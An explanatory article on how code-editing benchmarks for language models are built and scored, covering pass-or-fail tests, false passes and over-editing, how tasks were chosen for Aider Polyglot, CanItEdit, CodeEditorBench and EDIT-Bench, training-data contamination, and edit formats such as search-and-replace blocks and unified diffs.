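# Measuring how well language models edit code: benchmark design, pass-or-fail tests and what they miss

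## What a code edit is and how tests score it

A code-editing benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes existing code. In each task, the model receives some code and a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a crash or add an option, and must return the changed code. A program then usually runs tests on the result and records a pass or a fail. The model's score is the share of tasks it passes.

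Users often ask for such edits. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, found 4,188 that contained code. In 831 of them, about 19%, the user wanted existing code changed. According to Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, people increasingly use the scores as a proxy for real use when deciding whether a model belongs in a coding tool such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

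### Changing code and writing it from nothing

Cassano and colleagues write an edit as a function, M(c, I) → c′. The model M takes the original code c and the instruction I, and returns the modified code c′. A model that writes a program from scratch has only I. Having c helps because it already contains most of the right answer, but the model must also find where the change belongs and leave everything else as it was.

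Finding where to make an edit can be a large part of the work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects, each with the change the project's own programmers made to solve it. The codebases averaged 438,000 lines, and the solutions added or removed an average of 33 lines.

An edit is expected to leave the rest of the program alone, but the request rarely says so. Someone who asks for a different date format doesn't add that the login page should keep working. Yet other parts of the program call the edited code and may depend on its quirks. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) contrast greenfield development, where programmers write new code from scratch, with brownfield maintenance, where they must change existing code without disturbing what surrounds it. In brownfield work, a colleague also has to read and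 approve every changed line.

### One bug and three edits

The function below should return the average of every window of neighbouring values. For the list 2, 4, 6 and a window of two, it should return 3 and 5.

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(values) - window):
        result.append(sum(values[i:i + window]) / window)
    return result
```

With three values and a window of two, the loop runs once where it should run twice, so the last average goes missing. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Suppose the request reads "The last average is missing, please fix it", and the benchmark has these tests:

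```python
assert moving_average([2, 4, 6], 2) == [3, 5]
assert moving_average([1, 1, 1, 5], 2) == [1, 1, 3]
assert moving_average([], 2) == []
```

Each line calls the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A task's tests together form its test suite. The tests on `[2, 4, 6]` and `[1, 1, 1, 5]` are fail-to-pass tests because they fail on the faulty function and pass after a correct edit. The test on `[]` is a pass-to-pass test because it passes both before and after, since the faulty function already handles the empty list correctly. Pass-to-pass tests check that an edit hasn't broken existing behaviour.

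The smallest repair changes one line:

```python
    for i in range(len(values) - window + 1):
```

A benchmark's authors would keep this as the reference solution, the edit that they accept as correct. A model might instead return a rewrite:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    if window < 1:
        raise ValueError("window must be at least 1")
    if len(values) < window:
        return []
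    total = sum(values[:window])
    averages = [total / window]
    for i in range(window, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - window]
        averages.append(total / window)
    return averages
```

Or it might notice that the loop stops one step early, and adjust the same line as the reference solution does, but wrongly:

```python
    for i in range(len(values) - 1):
```

| Version | `[2, 4, 6]` | `[1, 1, 1, 5]` | `[]` | Verdict |
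|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| One-line fix | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rewrite | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wrong fix | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The wrong fix passes because every test uses a window of two, which makes `len(values) - 1` equal to `len(values) - window + 1`. With the list 3, 3, 3, 3 and a window of three, it returns 3, 3, 2 instead of 3, 3. It also causes a code regression, meaning behaviour that worked before the edit no longer does. Given two values and a window of three, the faulty original correctly returned an empty list because there is no full window, but the wrong fix returns a meaningless average. A wrong edit that passes the tests is called a false pass. Adding the pass-to-pass test `moving_average([4, 4], 3) == []` would have caught this one.

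The rewrite computes the right averages, but it over-edits, meaning it changes more code than the request requires. It replaces all four lines of the function's body with ten, including a new method (a running total) and an error message that nobody asked for. A reviewer now has to check whether the running total is equivalent to the old sum, and on decimal fractions the two can round differently.

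Real models produce edits like the rewrite. Zhu and colleagues describe a function with an off-by-one error. They confirmed that a one-line fix passes all five of the task's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation and handling for missing values, among other things. Its version passed the same tests.

### Why benchmarks run the code

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, and it need not be a test suite. A 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues, which *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) summarises, covers oracles that testers derive from written specifications, contracts (conditions that the code must satisfy before and after it runs) and human knowledge, among other sources. A binary oracle returns only pass or fail, while a graded metric gives a score on a continuous scale, such as how much faster the code has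 become or how closely an edit resembles the reference solution.

According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), most researchers at the time scored generated code by comparing it with a reference solution. They either required an exact match or used a measure such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words. In the moving-average example, the wrong fix differs from the reference by a few characters in one line, so a text-similarity measure rates it as almost perfect. The rewrite is correct but gets a poor mark because it shares little with the reference beyond its opening line.

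The same thing happened with real output. Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of right and wrong answers from Codex, OpenAI's early code model. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Their more basic objection was that so many different programs can do the same job that no reference can represent them all.

Chen and colleagues scored code by running it. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with about eight tests each, and it counts an answer as right if it passes the tests, whatever the code looks like. They added that programmers judge code the same way, since a team usually accepts new code only once it passes its tests. Automatic tests also remove the need for a human judge, which makes scores easier to compare. Cassano and colleagues object to an earlier evaluation of code editing because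 its labels came from GPT-4 and from people, which makes it hard for later researchers to reproduce the scores or compare their own with them. A test suite run in a fixed software environment gives the same result for the same edit in any laboratory, unless the tests depend on chance or timing.

*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes HumanEval as effectively saturated and largely dropped from the evaluation of leading models. Benchmarks of both code writing and code editing still use its method of scoring code with tests.

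When tests decide the score, "correct" means only "correct on the tested inputs". In *CodeEditorBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) define an answer as correct if and only if it produces the expected output for every input in the task's test collection. By that definition the wrong fix to `moving_average` is correct. How often wrong edits pass depends on the suite. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) estimates that about 1.85% of the edits that pass its tests are wrong, and notes that no finite set of tests can rule such cases out. Thin suites do much worse. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a 2023 study in which stronger tests for HumanEval lowered the pass rates of several leading models by 19% to 29% and reversed some rankings. These results suggest that passing a careful suite is good evidence that the requested change works, but passing a suite of three or four tests is weak evidence.

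### From verdicts to a pass rate

Almost all of these benchmarks treat the suite as a binary oracle. Write v = 1 if the edited code passes every test of its task, and v = 0 otherwise. For a benchmark of N tasks, with one answer from the model per task,

pass rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Researchers also call this figure pass@1. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers passes. Drawing just k answers per task gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c answers that pass, and compute for each task

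pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over the tasks. If one answer out of four passes, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, the plain share of answers that pass. Code editing calls mostly for pass@1, since a programmer who asks for a change wants one edit back and may have no tests with which to pick the best of ten.

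The program that does all this is the harness. It prompts the model, applies the edit and runs the tests. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, for each task the harness

1. resets the project to its state before the change and installs it;
2. adds the task's tests;
3. applies the model's edit, and tries to repair the edit's formatting if it will not apply;
4. runs the tests and compares the results with the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

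The model solves the task only if every test on both lists passes. An edit that cannot be applied scores zero, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

The all-or-nothing rule discards information. To see how much, Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 successfully applied edits by Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. Only 110 solved their task. Another 26 made the full requested change but broke something else, and 35 made part of it. In 471 cases the edit changed no relevant test result, so the problem remained and nothing broke. The remaining 436 left the problem unsolved and broke working behaviour. All 968 failures count the same in the pass rate, although a programmer would much rather receive an edit that does nothing than one that breaks working code.

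Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed would reward a model even if it changed nothing, because the original code already passes all the pass-to-pass tests. The median task in *SWE-bench* has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a model that returned the code unchanged would score 51 out of 52. Requiring every test to pass is crude, but it would give that model no credit.

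### What a pass leaves open

Fail-to-pass tests directly check whether the model made the requested change, which is what a pass rate measures best. The result can still be wrong when all the tests are similar, as the incorrect fix to `moving_average` shows.

Pass-to-pass tests can catch edits that break existing behaviour, but only where someone has written tests for that behaviour. They cannot catch a needless rewrite that preserves behaviour. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* points out that unit tests reward a full regeneration, a set of hard-coded outputs and a minimal fix equally. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited the tests of two editing benchmarks and concluded that both establish whether a model made the edit more reliably than whether it made only that edit.

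The edits to `moving_average` and their tests don't show whether the model that wrote the edits still does other work well. Developers who want better edits often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of one kind of task, and this can make it worse at other tasks. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,141 examples of broken code with the smallest possible repair. Afterwards it fixed 93% of new test cases with the kinds of bug it had trained on, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems that call for new programs, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. They had to run LiveCodeBench before and after the training to detect this loss.

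## Choosing the editing tasks

A pass rate measures a model only on the benchmark's tasks, so much of its meaning depends on how those tasks were chosen. The best-known editing benchmarks took theirs from four sources: exercises for people learning to program, problems that programmers wrote specially, programming contests, and requests that developers typed while working. Exercises and contest problems have clear instructions and often come with tests, but they have little in common with the everyday editing that developers' requests capture. Those requests come without tests, and many are vague.

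### Exercises for learners

Aider is an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a language model. Its creator, Paul Gauthier, built a benchmark to find out which models edit reliably, using tasks from Exercism, a website that teaches programming. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* explains that the benchmark has 133 Python exercises, each with written instructions, a file of stub code and a set of unit tests. A stub gives the name of a function or class but leaves the body empty, as in `def leap_year(year): pass`, and the model has to fill in the body.

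Such exercises are convenient for benchmark builders because teachers have already written careful instructions and tests, and Exercism offers many of the same exercises in other programming languages. But they test little of what editing involves. The original code is nearly empty, so the model has nothing to search for and little to break, and the task is close to writing code from scratch. Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* calls it editing because the new code has to fit into existing code and the model has to apply its changes to the file without human help.

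According to *Aider Polyglot*, a description of the benchmark's successor by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model gets two attempts at each exercise. The second attempt involves more editing, because the model sees the test errors from its failed first attempt and has to repair its own code. The main score counts exercises solved on either attempt, so it is more generous than pass@1.

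By late 2024 the 133 exercises had become too easy. Aider (2024) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 112 of them (84.2%), leaving only 21 on which a better model could outscore it. New models were setting records by solving just one or two more exercises than the previous best. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, could solve half. An exercise that every model solves doesn't help show which model is better.

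### How Polyglot picked its 225 exercises

The replacement, Aider Polyglot, was meant to spread the leading models of the day over a range from about 5% to 50%. Gauthier got there by filtering:

1. He took all 697 exercises that Exercism offered in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.
2. Seven models attempted every exercise: Claude Sonnet and Haiku, OpenAI's o1 Mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen 32B Coder Instruct.
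3. For each exercise, he counted how many of the seven had solved it.
4. He kept the 225 exercises that three or fewer models had solved, and dropped the other 472.

The first two columns below come from the published table. Multiplying them gives the number of successful attempts.

| Models that solved the exercise | Exercises | Successful attempts | In Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 0 | yes |
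| 1 | 61 | 61 | yes |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | 48 | 144 | yes |
| 4 | 53 | 212 | no |
| 5 | 71 | 355 | no |
| 6 | 90 | 540 | no |
| 7 | 258 | 1,806 | no |

Seven models attempted each of the 697 exercises, and 3,218 of the 4,879 attempts (66%) succeeded. The success rate was 19% (305 of 1,575 attempts) on the 225 exercises that were kept and 88% on the 472 that were removed.

So the average fell from 66% to 19% without any change in the models. A model that scores 19% on Polyglot fails about four out of five of the exercises that its contemporaries found hardest, not four out of five programming exercises in general. The average would have been 13% if Gauthier had kept only the exercises that two or fewer models solved, and 27% if the limit had been four. Polyglot scores are useful for comparing models with each other, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would succeed at other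 tasks.

The filter worked as intended for comparing models, at least for a while. OpenAI's o1 ranked first with 62%, leaving 86 exercises unsolved. By April 2025, Aider listed o1's successor, o3, at 79.6%, far above the intended range.

### Why the filter favours newcomers

Polyglot includes only exercises that at least four of the seven models failed. Some of those failures happened because the exercise is hard for any model, and others because of bad luck or a weakness peculiar to the model that failed. A model outside the seven also faces the hard exercises, but its own failures played no part in choosing them.

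Choosing exercises that most of a group of models fail can make those models look worse than an equally good model outside the group. Suppose eight models each have a 50% chance of solving any exercise, independently of the others, and a benchmark keeps only the exercises that three or fewer of the first seven solved. Those seven models can pass or fail in 128 equally likely patterns. Of these, 64 have three passes or fewer, and those 64 contain 154 passes in all. The seven models therefore average 154 / (64 × 7), or 34%, on the remaining exercises. The eighth model still scores 50%, so it appears to lead by 16 points.

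At the other extreme, if every model found the same exercises hard, the filter would not distort comparisons. The published table suggests that the real case is closer to this. If the seven models' failures had been independent, we would expect all seven to have solved at most about 38 of the 697 exercises, and fewer than one exercise to have gone unsolved. In fact, all seven solved 258, and 66 were solved by none of them. Most of the difficulty comes from the exercises themselves, so the real advantage for newcomers is probably well below 16 points.

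It's hard to say how much the filter lowered the seven models' scores. On the old benchmark, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 84.2%. On Polyglot, o1 scored 61.7% and Sonnet 45.3%, and only Sonnet was among the seven. The filter may explain some of that gap, but o1 may also be better at hard exercises, and the old benchmark had too few of those to show it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not among the seven either, scored slightly below DeepSeek V2.5 and GPT-4o on the old benchmark and above both on the new one, as we would expect from the bias. But o1 Mini, which was one of the seven, also overtook both.

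Luck seems to have had little effect on the filtering. The seven models' scores on the first Polyglot leaderboard work out at a total of 339 solved exercises, against 305 in the filtering table, so the leaderboard must include some fresh attempts. If the filter had mostly caught unlucky failures, the leaderboard total would be much higher. This comparison would not reveal a lasting weakness of one model, because that model would fail the same exercise again. Repeating the filter with a different group of seven would be a better check.

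Gauthier had met the same problem months earlier on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. He ran GPT-4o on every task, then gave Claude 3 Opus only those where GPT-4o had found no plausible solution. Aider (2024) warned that comparing the two models' results directly was unfair, because GPT-4o got the first attempt at the easy problems. Newer benchmarks still select tasks in this way. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of tasks in less common programming languages, chose tasks by how difficult they were for Qwen 3.8 27B and acknowledges that this may bias that model's score.

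A benchmark can report scores on hard tasks separately without treating some models differently from others. EDIT-Bench ran 40 models on every problem and classed a problem as hard if 20 or fewer of them solved it, so every model's results helped decide which problems were hard. It also reports scores on the full set. A 41st model scored only on the hard problems would be treated differently, because its results played no part in selecting them.

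### Problems written for the purpose

Cassano and colleagues recruited eight experienced Python programmers, one of them as lead, to write the 105 problems in CanItEdit from scratch. For each problem, a programmer drafted a short description for the lead to review, then wrote the original code and tests, the reference solution, and the instructions, in that order. The team discussed the problems in weekly meetings. When a problem was finished, the lead had models attempt it to check that they passed and failed for sensible reasons.

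The team filled a quota of 35 tasks for each of three kinds of edit, using a classification of software maintenance from 1976. Corrective edits fix errors, adaptive edits meet new requirements, and perfective edits improve existing features. In one problem, the original code defines a class called `C4`, which represents the four quarter-turns of a rotation, and the request is to make it represent eight eighth-turns. The model has to change the class's name, its description, the size it returns and its list of angles. Each change is easy, but the challenge is to make all of them consistently, which an exercise that starts from an empty stub can't test.

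Each piece of code also has two instructions. The "lazy" one is short, like something a busy user would type, and the "descriptive" one spells out the details. They average about 36 and 82 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The 105 pieces of code therefore make 210 problems, and both versions of a problem share the same reference solution and tests. Because only the wording differs, a gap between a model's two scores shows how much it depends on having the details spelled out. This comparison would be less clean with real requests, since a vague request and a precise one usually concern different code.

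This approach limits the benchmark's size and breadth. With 35 problems in a category, one problem moves the category's score by almost three percentage points. The original code averages 43 lines, all of it in Python, and only 22 problems use an outside library such as NumPy. The equal quotas make the three kinds of edit easy to compare, but they don't reflect how often programmers make each kind. The problems, written to order by eight people, also tend towards neat puzzles. Of the 105 problems, 39 concern data structures and algorithms and another 25 concern mathematics.

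### Contest problems

For CodeEditorBench, Guo and colleagues wanted far more tasks than a small team could write. They collected problems and solutions from LeetCode, a website of interview-style programming puzzles, and from four research datasets, and discarded any code longer than 800 lines or 1,000 tokens. This gave them 7,961 tasks in C++, Java and Python, of four types:

- **Debugging.** The researchers had a language model insert between one and four errors into the code, choosing from 14 types such as an unclosed bracket, a wrong index or a faulty condition.
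- **Translating.** The model rewrites a program in another of the three languages.
- **Polishing.** The model makes a correct program faster or less hungry for memory without changing what it does. Tests alone can't judge this, so it has its own scoring rule.
- **Requirement switching.** The model receives a program that solves one problem and has to turn it into a program that solves a related one.

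Requirement switching needs pairs of related problems. LeetCode lists similar questions under many of its puzzles, and the researchers used those as strong pairs. They made weaker pairs by grouping problems that shared at least four topic tags, then keeping those whose descriptions had a similarity of at least 0.92 when compared using BERT, an older language model.

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do and which inputs it must accept, so there is little room to dispute whether an answer is right. With thousands of tasks, a difference of two or three points between models is also much less likely to be due to chance than on CanItEdit.

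But generating tasks from a recipe limits what they can test. Half of the 14 error types are syntax errors, such as a missing colon, which a programmer's tools point out before the program runs. None of the 14 resembles a bug caused by misunderstanding what the program is for. Cassano and colleagues also object that the benchmark uses fixed prompts, so every debugging task makes the same request to correct the errors, and the model never has to work out what someone wants.

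Requirement switching is often more like solving a new problem with a hint than editing. Across the models that Guo and colleagues tested, 11% of answers to switching tasks passed, compared with 22% for debugging and 33% for translating. A low score on switching tasks may reflect weak problem-solving more than weak editing.

### Requests from working developers

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EDIT-Bench*, started from what developers actually ask for. They wrote an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and gave users free access to strong models through it. A user highlighted some code and typed a request, the extension showed edits from two models, and the user accepted one or neither. The researchers turned these records into a benchmark in five steps:

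1. They collected 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted.
2. They kept requests about Python and JavaScript code, which left just over 1,700.
3. They removed near-repeats, trivial requests such as adding one parameter, and requests about style such as adding a comment. About 470 remained.
4. Five programmers tried to write tests for these and succeeded with 109.
5. GPT-4o translated the comments in each problem, so that every problem existed in five human languages, for a total of 540.

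The published counts differ slightly. The conference version of *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 545, or five versions each of 109 problems. An appendix to the earlier version lists 113 problems, 104 in Python and nine in JavaScript. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, who audited the benchmark, counted 108 problems, which gives a total of 540. Either total provides only about as much evidence as 109 separate problems, because the five versions of a problem share the same code and goal, so a model that solves one will probably solve most of the others.

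The benefit of this method is clear from the requests. One user wrote only "do not use R style, use python style". Others pasted in an error message and nothing else. In one problem the whole request is the word "remove". The user had highlighted no code to delete, but the file contained faulty functions called `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`, so the user presumably wanted these to work. CanItEdit's lazy instructions are also short, but their writers took care to keep them unambiguous, so a model that handles them well might still misread "remove". Chi and colleagues found that requests in the hard half of their benchmark were almost five times shorter than in the rest.

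EDIT-Bench kept only about one in 25 accepted edits, and each selection step changed the mix of tasks. Starting from accepted edits left out the roughly 15% of cases in which the user rejected both models' attempts, and some of those may have been the hardest requests. PHP made up 18% of the code that users worked on, but the benchmark has no PHP tasks. Requiring tests removed three quarters of the problems that the researchers had already judged interesting. The remaining tasks come from real requests, but only from those that a test suite can check.

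Where the tasks come from appears to affect which models score well. Across 17 models scored on both EDIT-Bench and Polyglot, Chi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two benchmarks, where 1 means perfect agreement. That figure is imprecise with so few models, but the scores should agree much better if both benchmarks measured one general editing skill.

### Compared with everyday work

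In their 2026 audit, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur asked how closely editing benchmarks match developers' work. They began with 180 code benchmarks from an existing survey, added EDIT-Bench, and looked for those that test editing in general, score answers with tests and use instructions written by people. Only CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench qualified. They excluded CodeEditorBench because they judged its instructions to be machine-written.

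The comparison used three records of real activity. Copilot Arena logs how programmers use AI suggestions in their editor. AIDev collects pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. GitHub's yearly Octoverse report covers the programming languages used on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

Over 90% of the problems in the two benchmarks are in Python, which accounts for 20% to 30% of real AI-assisted coding. Neither benchmark includes TypeScript, now the most-used language on GitHub, or Java, C#, Go or Rust. Polyglot, which the audit did not cover, does better, with 26 to 49 exercises in each of six languages, but it has no TypeScript either.

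The range of edit types is just as narrow. New features and bug fixes make up 79% of EDIT-Bench and 86% of CanItEdit. About 31% of the pull requests that people write and 20% of those that AI agents write are for documentation, routine upkeep, build scripts or the automatic checks that run on each change. Neither benchmark has any problems of these kinds, and each has only two that involve writing tests.

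The table shows the share of problems in several fields of programming, next to that field's share of the activity in Copilot Arena.

| Field | Copilot Arena | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend (servers and databases) | 26% | 0% | 13.9% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 20% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Data processing | 15% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| AI and machine learning | 7% | 12.4% | 36.1% |
| Games | 3% | 6.7% | 8.3% |

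Algorithm design makes up 68.6% of CanItEdit but 18% of the real activity. EDIT-Bench is closer to the everyday mix, as one would expect from its source, but its share of machine learning tasks is five times that of the real activity.

These comparisons are approximate. Copilot Arena records code completions, which are not quite the same as edits, AIDev records changes at the scale of a whole pull request, and a language model sorted the benchmark problems into categories. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur call the three records the best available anchors, not exact targets. Still, these limitations could not plausibly justify a share of zero. It is unclear how much the imbalance matters. If models ranked the same way on Python puzzles as on TypeScript web pages, a lopsided benchmark would still lead to the right choice of model. The audit did not run models on the missing kinds of work, so it shows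 only that the scores are untested there.

Some of the gaps follow from pass-or-fail testing itself, which excludes whole categories of work that tests can't judge. No test suite can decide whether a paragraph of documentation has become clearer, and EDIT-Bench dropped requests to add a comment before anyone tried to write tests for them.

The audit also found that 31 of EDIT-Bench's 108 problems share their code with at least one other problem, which leaves 86 distinct pieces of code. Eleven problems come from one program for loading a set of captioned photographs, and the versions differ only in their import statements, the lines that load outside libraries. Whether a model understands that program can therefore affect its results on up to eleven tasks, a tenth of the benchmark. CanItEdit has only three overlapping pairs. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur suggest counting such problems once, or reporting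 scores by distinct code.

### When the answers are public

Contamination means that benchmark material has reached a model's training. The model may then pass a task because it remembers the answer, so the pass rate no longer measures how well it edits code. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues) describes three routes. The tasks or solutions may be in the training data itself. They may also arrive indirectly, through practice problems that another model generated. Finally, a developer may keep choosing whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark, which fits the model to the test even if it never saw a solution.

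Memorization is an especially serious risk when editing tasks derive from published programs. Guo and colleagues made their debugging tasks by adding faults to code that others had already published. A model that has memorized the original code can reproduce it without finding the fault.

Solutions to benchmark problems often leak directly into training data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched two large public training collections for solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and found them for a significant part of both. Models did much better on problems when they had seen similar solutions in training, and neither the length nor the difficulty of the problems explained the difference.

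Solutions to larger tasks also end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as one of two main reasons for abandoning that benchmark, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The other was that some tests rejected correct answers. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic has screened several SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation and excluded the problems it flagged from its headline scores.

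Memorisation also varies between models, so it can change their ranking as well as inflate their scores. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models rebuild public software projects from a written specification, then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each model's code also appeared in the original. More than half matched on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5, two for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for eight other models. Claude Fable 5's highest share on a single task was 98%.

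*SWE Atlas* includes tasks that ask models to reorganise code, based on changes that are public in each project's history. It concludes that the models wrote their own solutions rather than copying the original changes. In solutions that passed, the average overlap between the lines a model added and the lines in the original change was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 would mean identical sets of lines. This rules out wholesale copying, but a model could remember the general approach and still write different lines.

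None of these studies examined Exercism, so they don't show how much contamination adds to Aider's scores. There is good reason to suspect some, because the exercises are in public repositories and learners have posted solutions online for years. The Polyglot filter gives a little protection, since an exercise that most of the seven models had memorised would have been solved too often to be kept. That protection covers only the training data of those models as of 2024. Gauthier then put the 225 selected exercises on GitHub, where the developers of every later model could collect them.

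Selecting problems by date is a more deliberate defence against leakage. Guo and colleagues removed older problems from CodeEditorBench to make a second version, CodeEditorBench Plus, and compared the scores. In debugging, GPT-4 solved 49% of the full set and 32% of the newer one, and all 19 models did worse on the newer set. The researchers took the drop as a sign of possible leakage, but the newer problems could also be harder or of a different mix. In translation, eight of the 19 models scored higher on the newer set, which memorisation of old problems cannot explain.

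A date filter also stops working over time, because the next generation of models trains on data from after the cut-off. *Longtail-SWE* therefore automates its collection so that it can gather tasks created after any given date. Chi and colleagues plan something similar with new requests from their extension, although people still have to write the tests. Handwritten problems are less likely to be in training data at first, as Cassano and colleagues argue for CanItEdit, but those problems are now on GitHub too. Regularly replacing the tasks keeps them newer than the training data, but two models' scores from different years can't be compared unless someone runs both models again on the same tasks.

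## Instructing the model and reading its edit

Choices about the prompt, the reply format and the harness have moved some models' scores by more than ten points, so running two models on the same tasks isn't enough to make their scores comparable.

### What the model sees

EDIT-Bench's standard prompt contains the whole file, the user's instruction and the lines the user had highlighted. The model is told to change only the highlighted section and return the entire file. Chi and colleagues compared this prompt on seven models with two others, one without the highlighting and one that included both the highlighting and the position of the user's cursor.

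| Model | Code only | With highlighting | With highlighting and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |

The average barely changes from one prompt to the next (55.8%, 56.5% and 55.1%), but individual models' scores change a lot. GLM-4.6 rose from fifth place to a tie for second when the prompt included the highlighting, then dropped to last when it also included the cursor position. That drop of almost 12 points is the largest effect in the test, and it's hard to see why one extra line in the prompt would make a model solve 63 fewer of the 540 problems. Chi and colleagues reached GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards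 requests to companies hosting the model, so a change of host may have contributed.

The benefit of highlighting is also hard to isolate because the code-only prompt omits both the highlighted lines and the sentence telling the model to leave the rest of the code alone. Chi and colleagues used the highlighting prompt for their main results because models generally did best with it. That choice lowered o3-mini's score by 3.7 points and moved it from second place to fourth among these seven models.

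Aider Polyglot's prompt, which Epoch AI reproduces, adds fixed rules to each exercise's instructions. The model must modify the listed files, keep the names of existing functions and classes, and use only standard libraries. Without the rule about names, a model could write a correct function under a new name and fail every test that calls it by its old name.

### One change in three formats

The prompt also sets the edit format, the form in which the model must return its change. Take the one-line repair to `moving_average`, which adds `+ 1` to the range of the loop. In the whole-file format, the model returns everything:

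```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(values) - window + 1):
        result.append(sum(values[i:i + window]) / window)
    return result
```

In a search-and-replace block, it quotes the old text and then gives the new text:

```
averages.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    for i in range(len(values) - window):
=======
    for i in range(len(values) - window + 1):
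>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A unified diff, the format that the version-control program Git uses to show changes, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. It usually includes up to three unchanged lines on either side:

```
--- averages.py
+++ averages.py
@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 def moving_average(values, window):
     result = []
-    for i in range(len(values) - window):
+    for i in range(len(values) - window + 1):
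         result.append(sum(values[i:i + window]) / window)
     return result
```

The numbers between the @ signs mean that the block covers five lines starting at line 1, both before and after the change. Confusingly, Aider's *Edit formats* uses "diff" for search-and-replace blocks and "udiff" for its version of unified diffs.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff turns the old code c and the new code c′ into an edit, and Patch applies an edit to the old code. For any c and c′, the format must satisfy

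Patch(c, Diff(c, c′)) = c′

Parsing is unambiguous when the model returns the whole file. Search-and-replace blocks can be ambiguous, because the file may itself contain a line that looks like one of the markers, such as a row of equals signs, and the harness then can't determine where the old text ends.

For this five-line file, a diff is longer than the whole file. For a 500-line file, the whole-file reply would be 500 lines long, while the other two would hardly grow. Output tokens cost money and make the user wait, so the choice of format matters more as files get longer. Cheng and colleagues found that whole-file replies averaged 648 tokens on the 80 CanItEdit problems with more than 300 tokens of code. A model they trained to reply with either the whole file or a diff, whichever was shorter, averaged 482 tokens and passed about as often (40.7% against 39.8%).

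Models don't choose well between edit formats without training. When Cheng and colleagues described a diff format to GPT-5, gave it one example and told it to use whichever format was shorter, it chose the shorter one 57% of the time.

### When the edit does not fit the file

Whole-file replies nearly always apply, since the harness only has to save them. But the model has to copy every unchanged line and may alter some by accident, and a long file may exceed the reply length limit. Models also sometimes replace code with a comment such as "rest of the code unchanged", and the omitted code is lost if the harness saves that reply.

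A search-and-replace block fails when the old text is missing from the file or appears more than once. If the model quotes the loop as `range(len(values)-window)`, without the spaces the file has around the minus sign, the text doesn't match, even though Python treats the two versions alike. If another function contains the same loop, the match is ambiguous, and the model should have quoted more of the surrounding lines.

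Harnesses handle these failures differently. The SWE-bench harness tries to repair the edit's formatting. Cheng and colleagues search again, ignoring differences in spacing and blank lines. Aider sends the model a description of the error and prompts it for a corrected copy. The same reply can therefore fail in one harness and pass in another.

Unified diffs require line numbers, which models often get wrong. Cheng and colleagues wrote a program that placed edits by line number and ignored the surrounding lines. Almost every edit applied, but a static-analysis check found extensive damage to the code, because many edits had landed in the wrong place. Successful application is therefore weak evidence that an edit is correct. *SWE-Tester* (2026), a project that trains models to write tests reproducing reported bugs, uses search-and-replace blocks partly to avoid line numbers.

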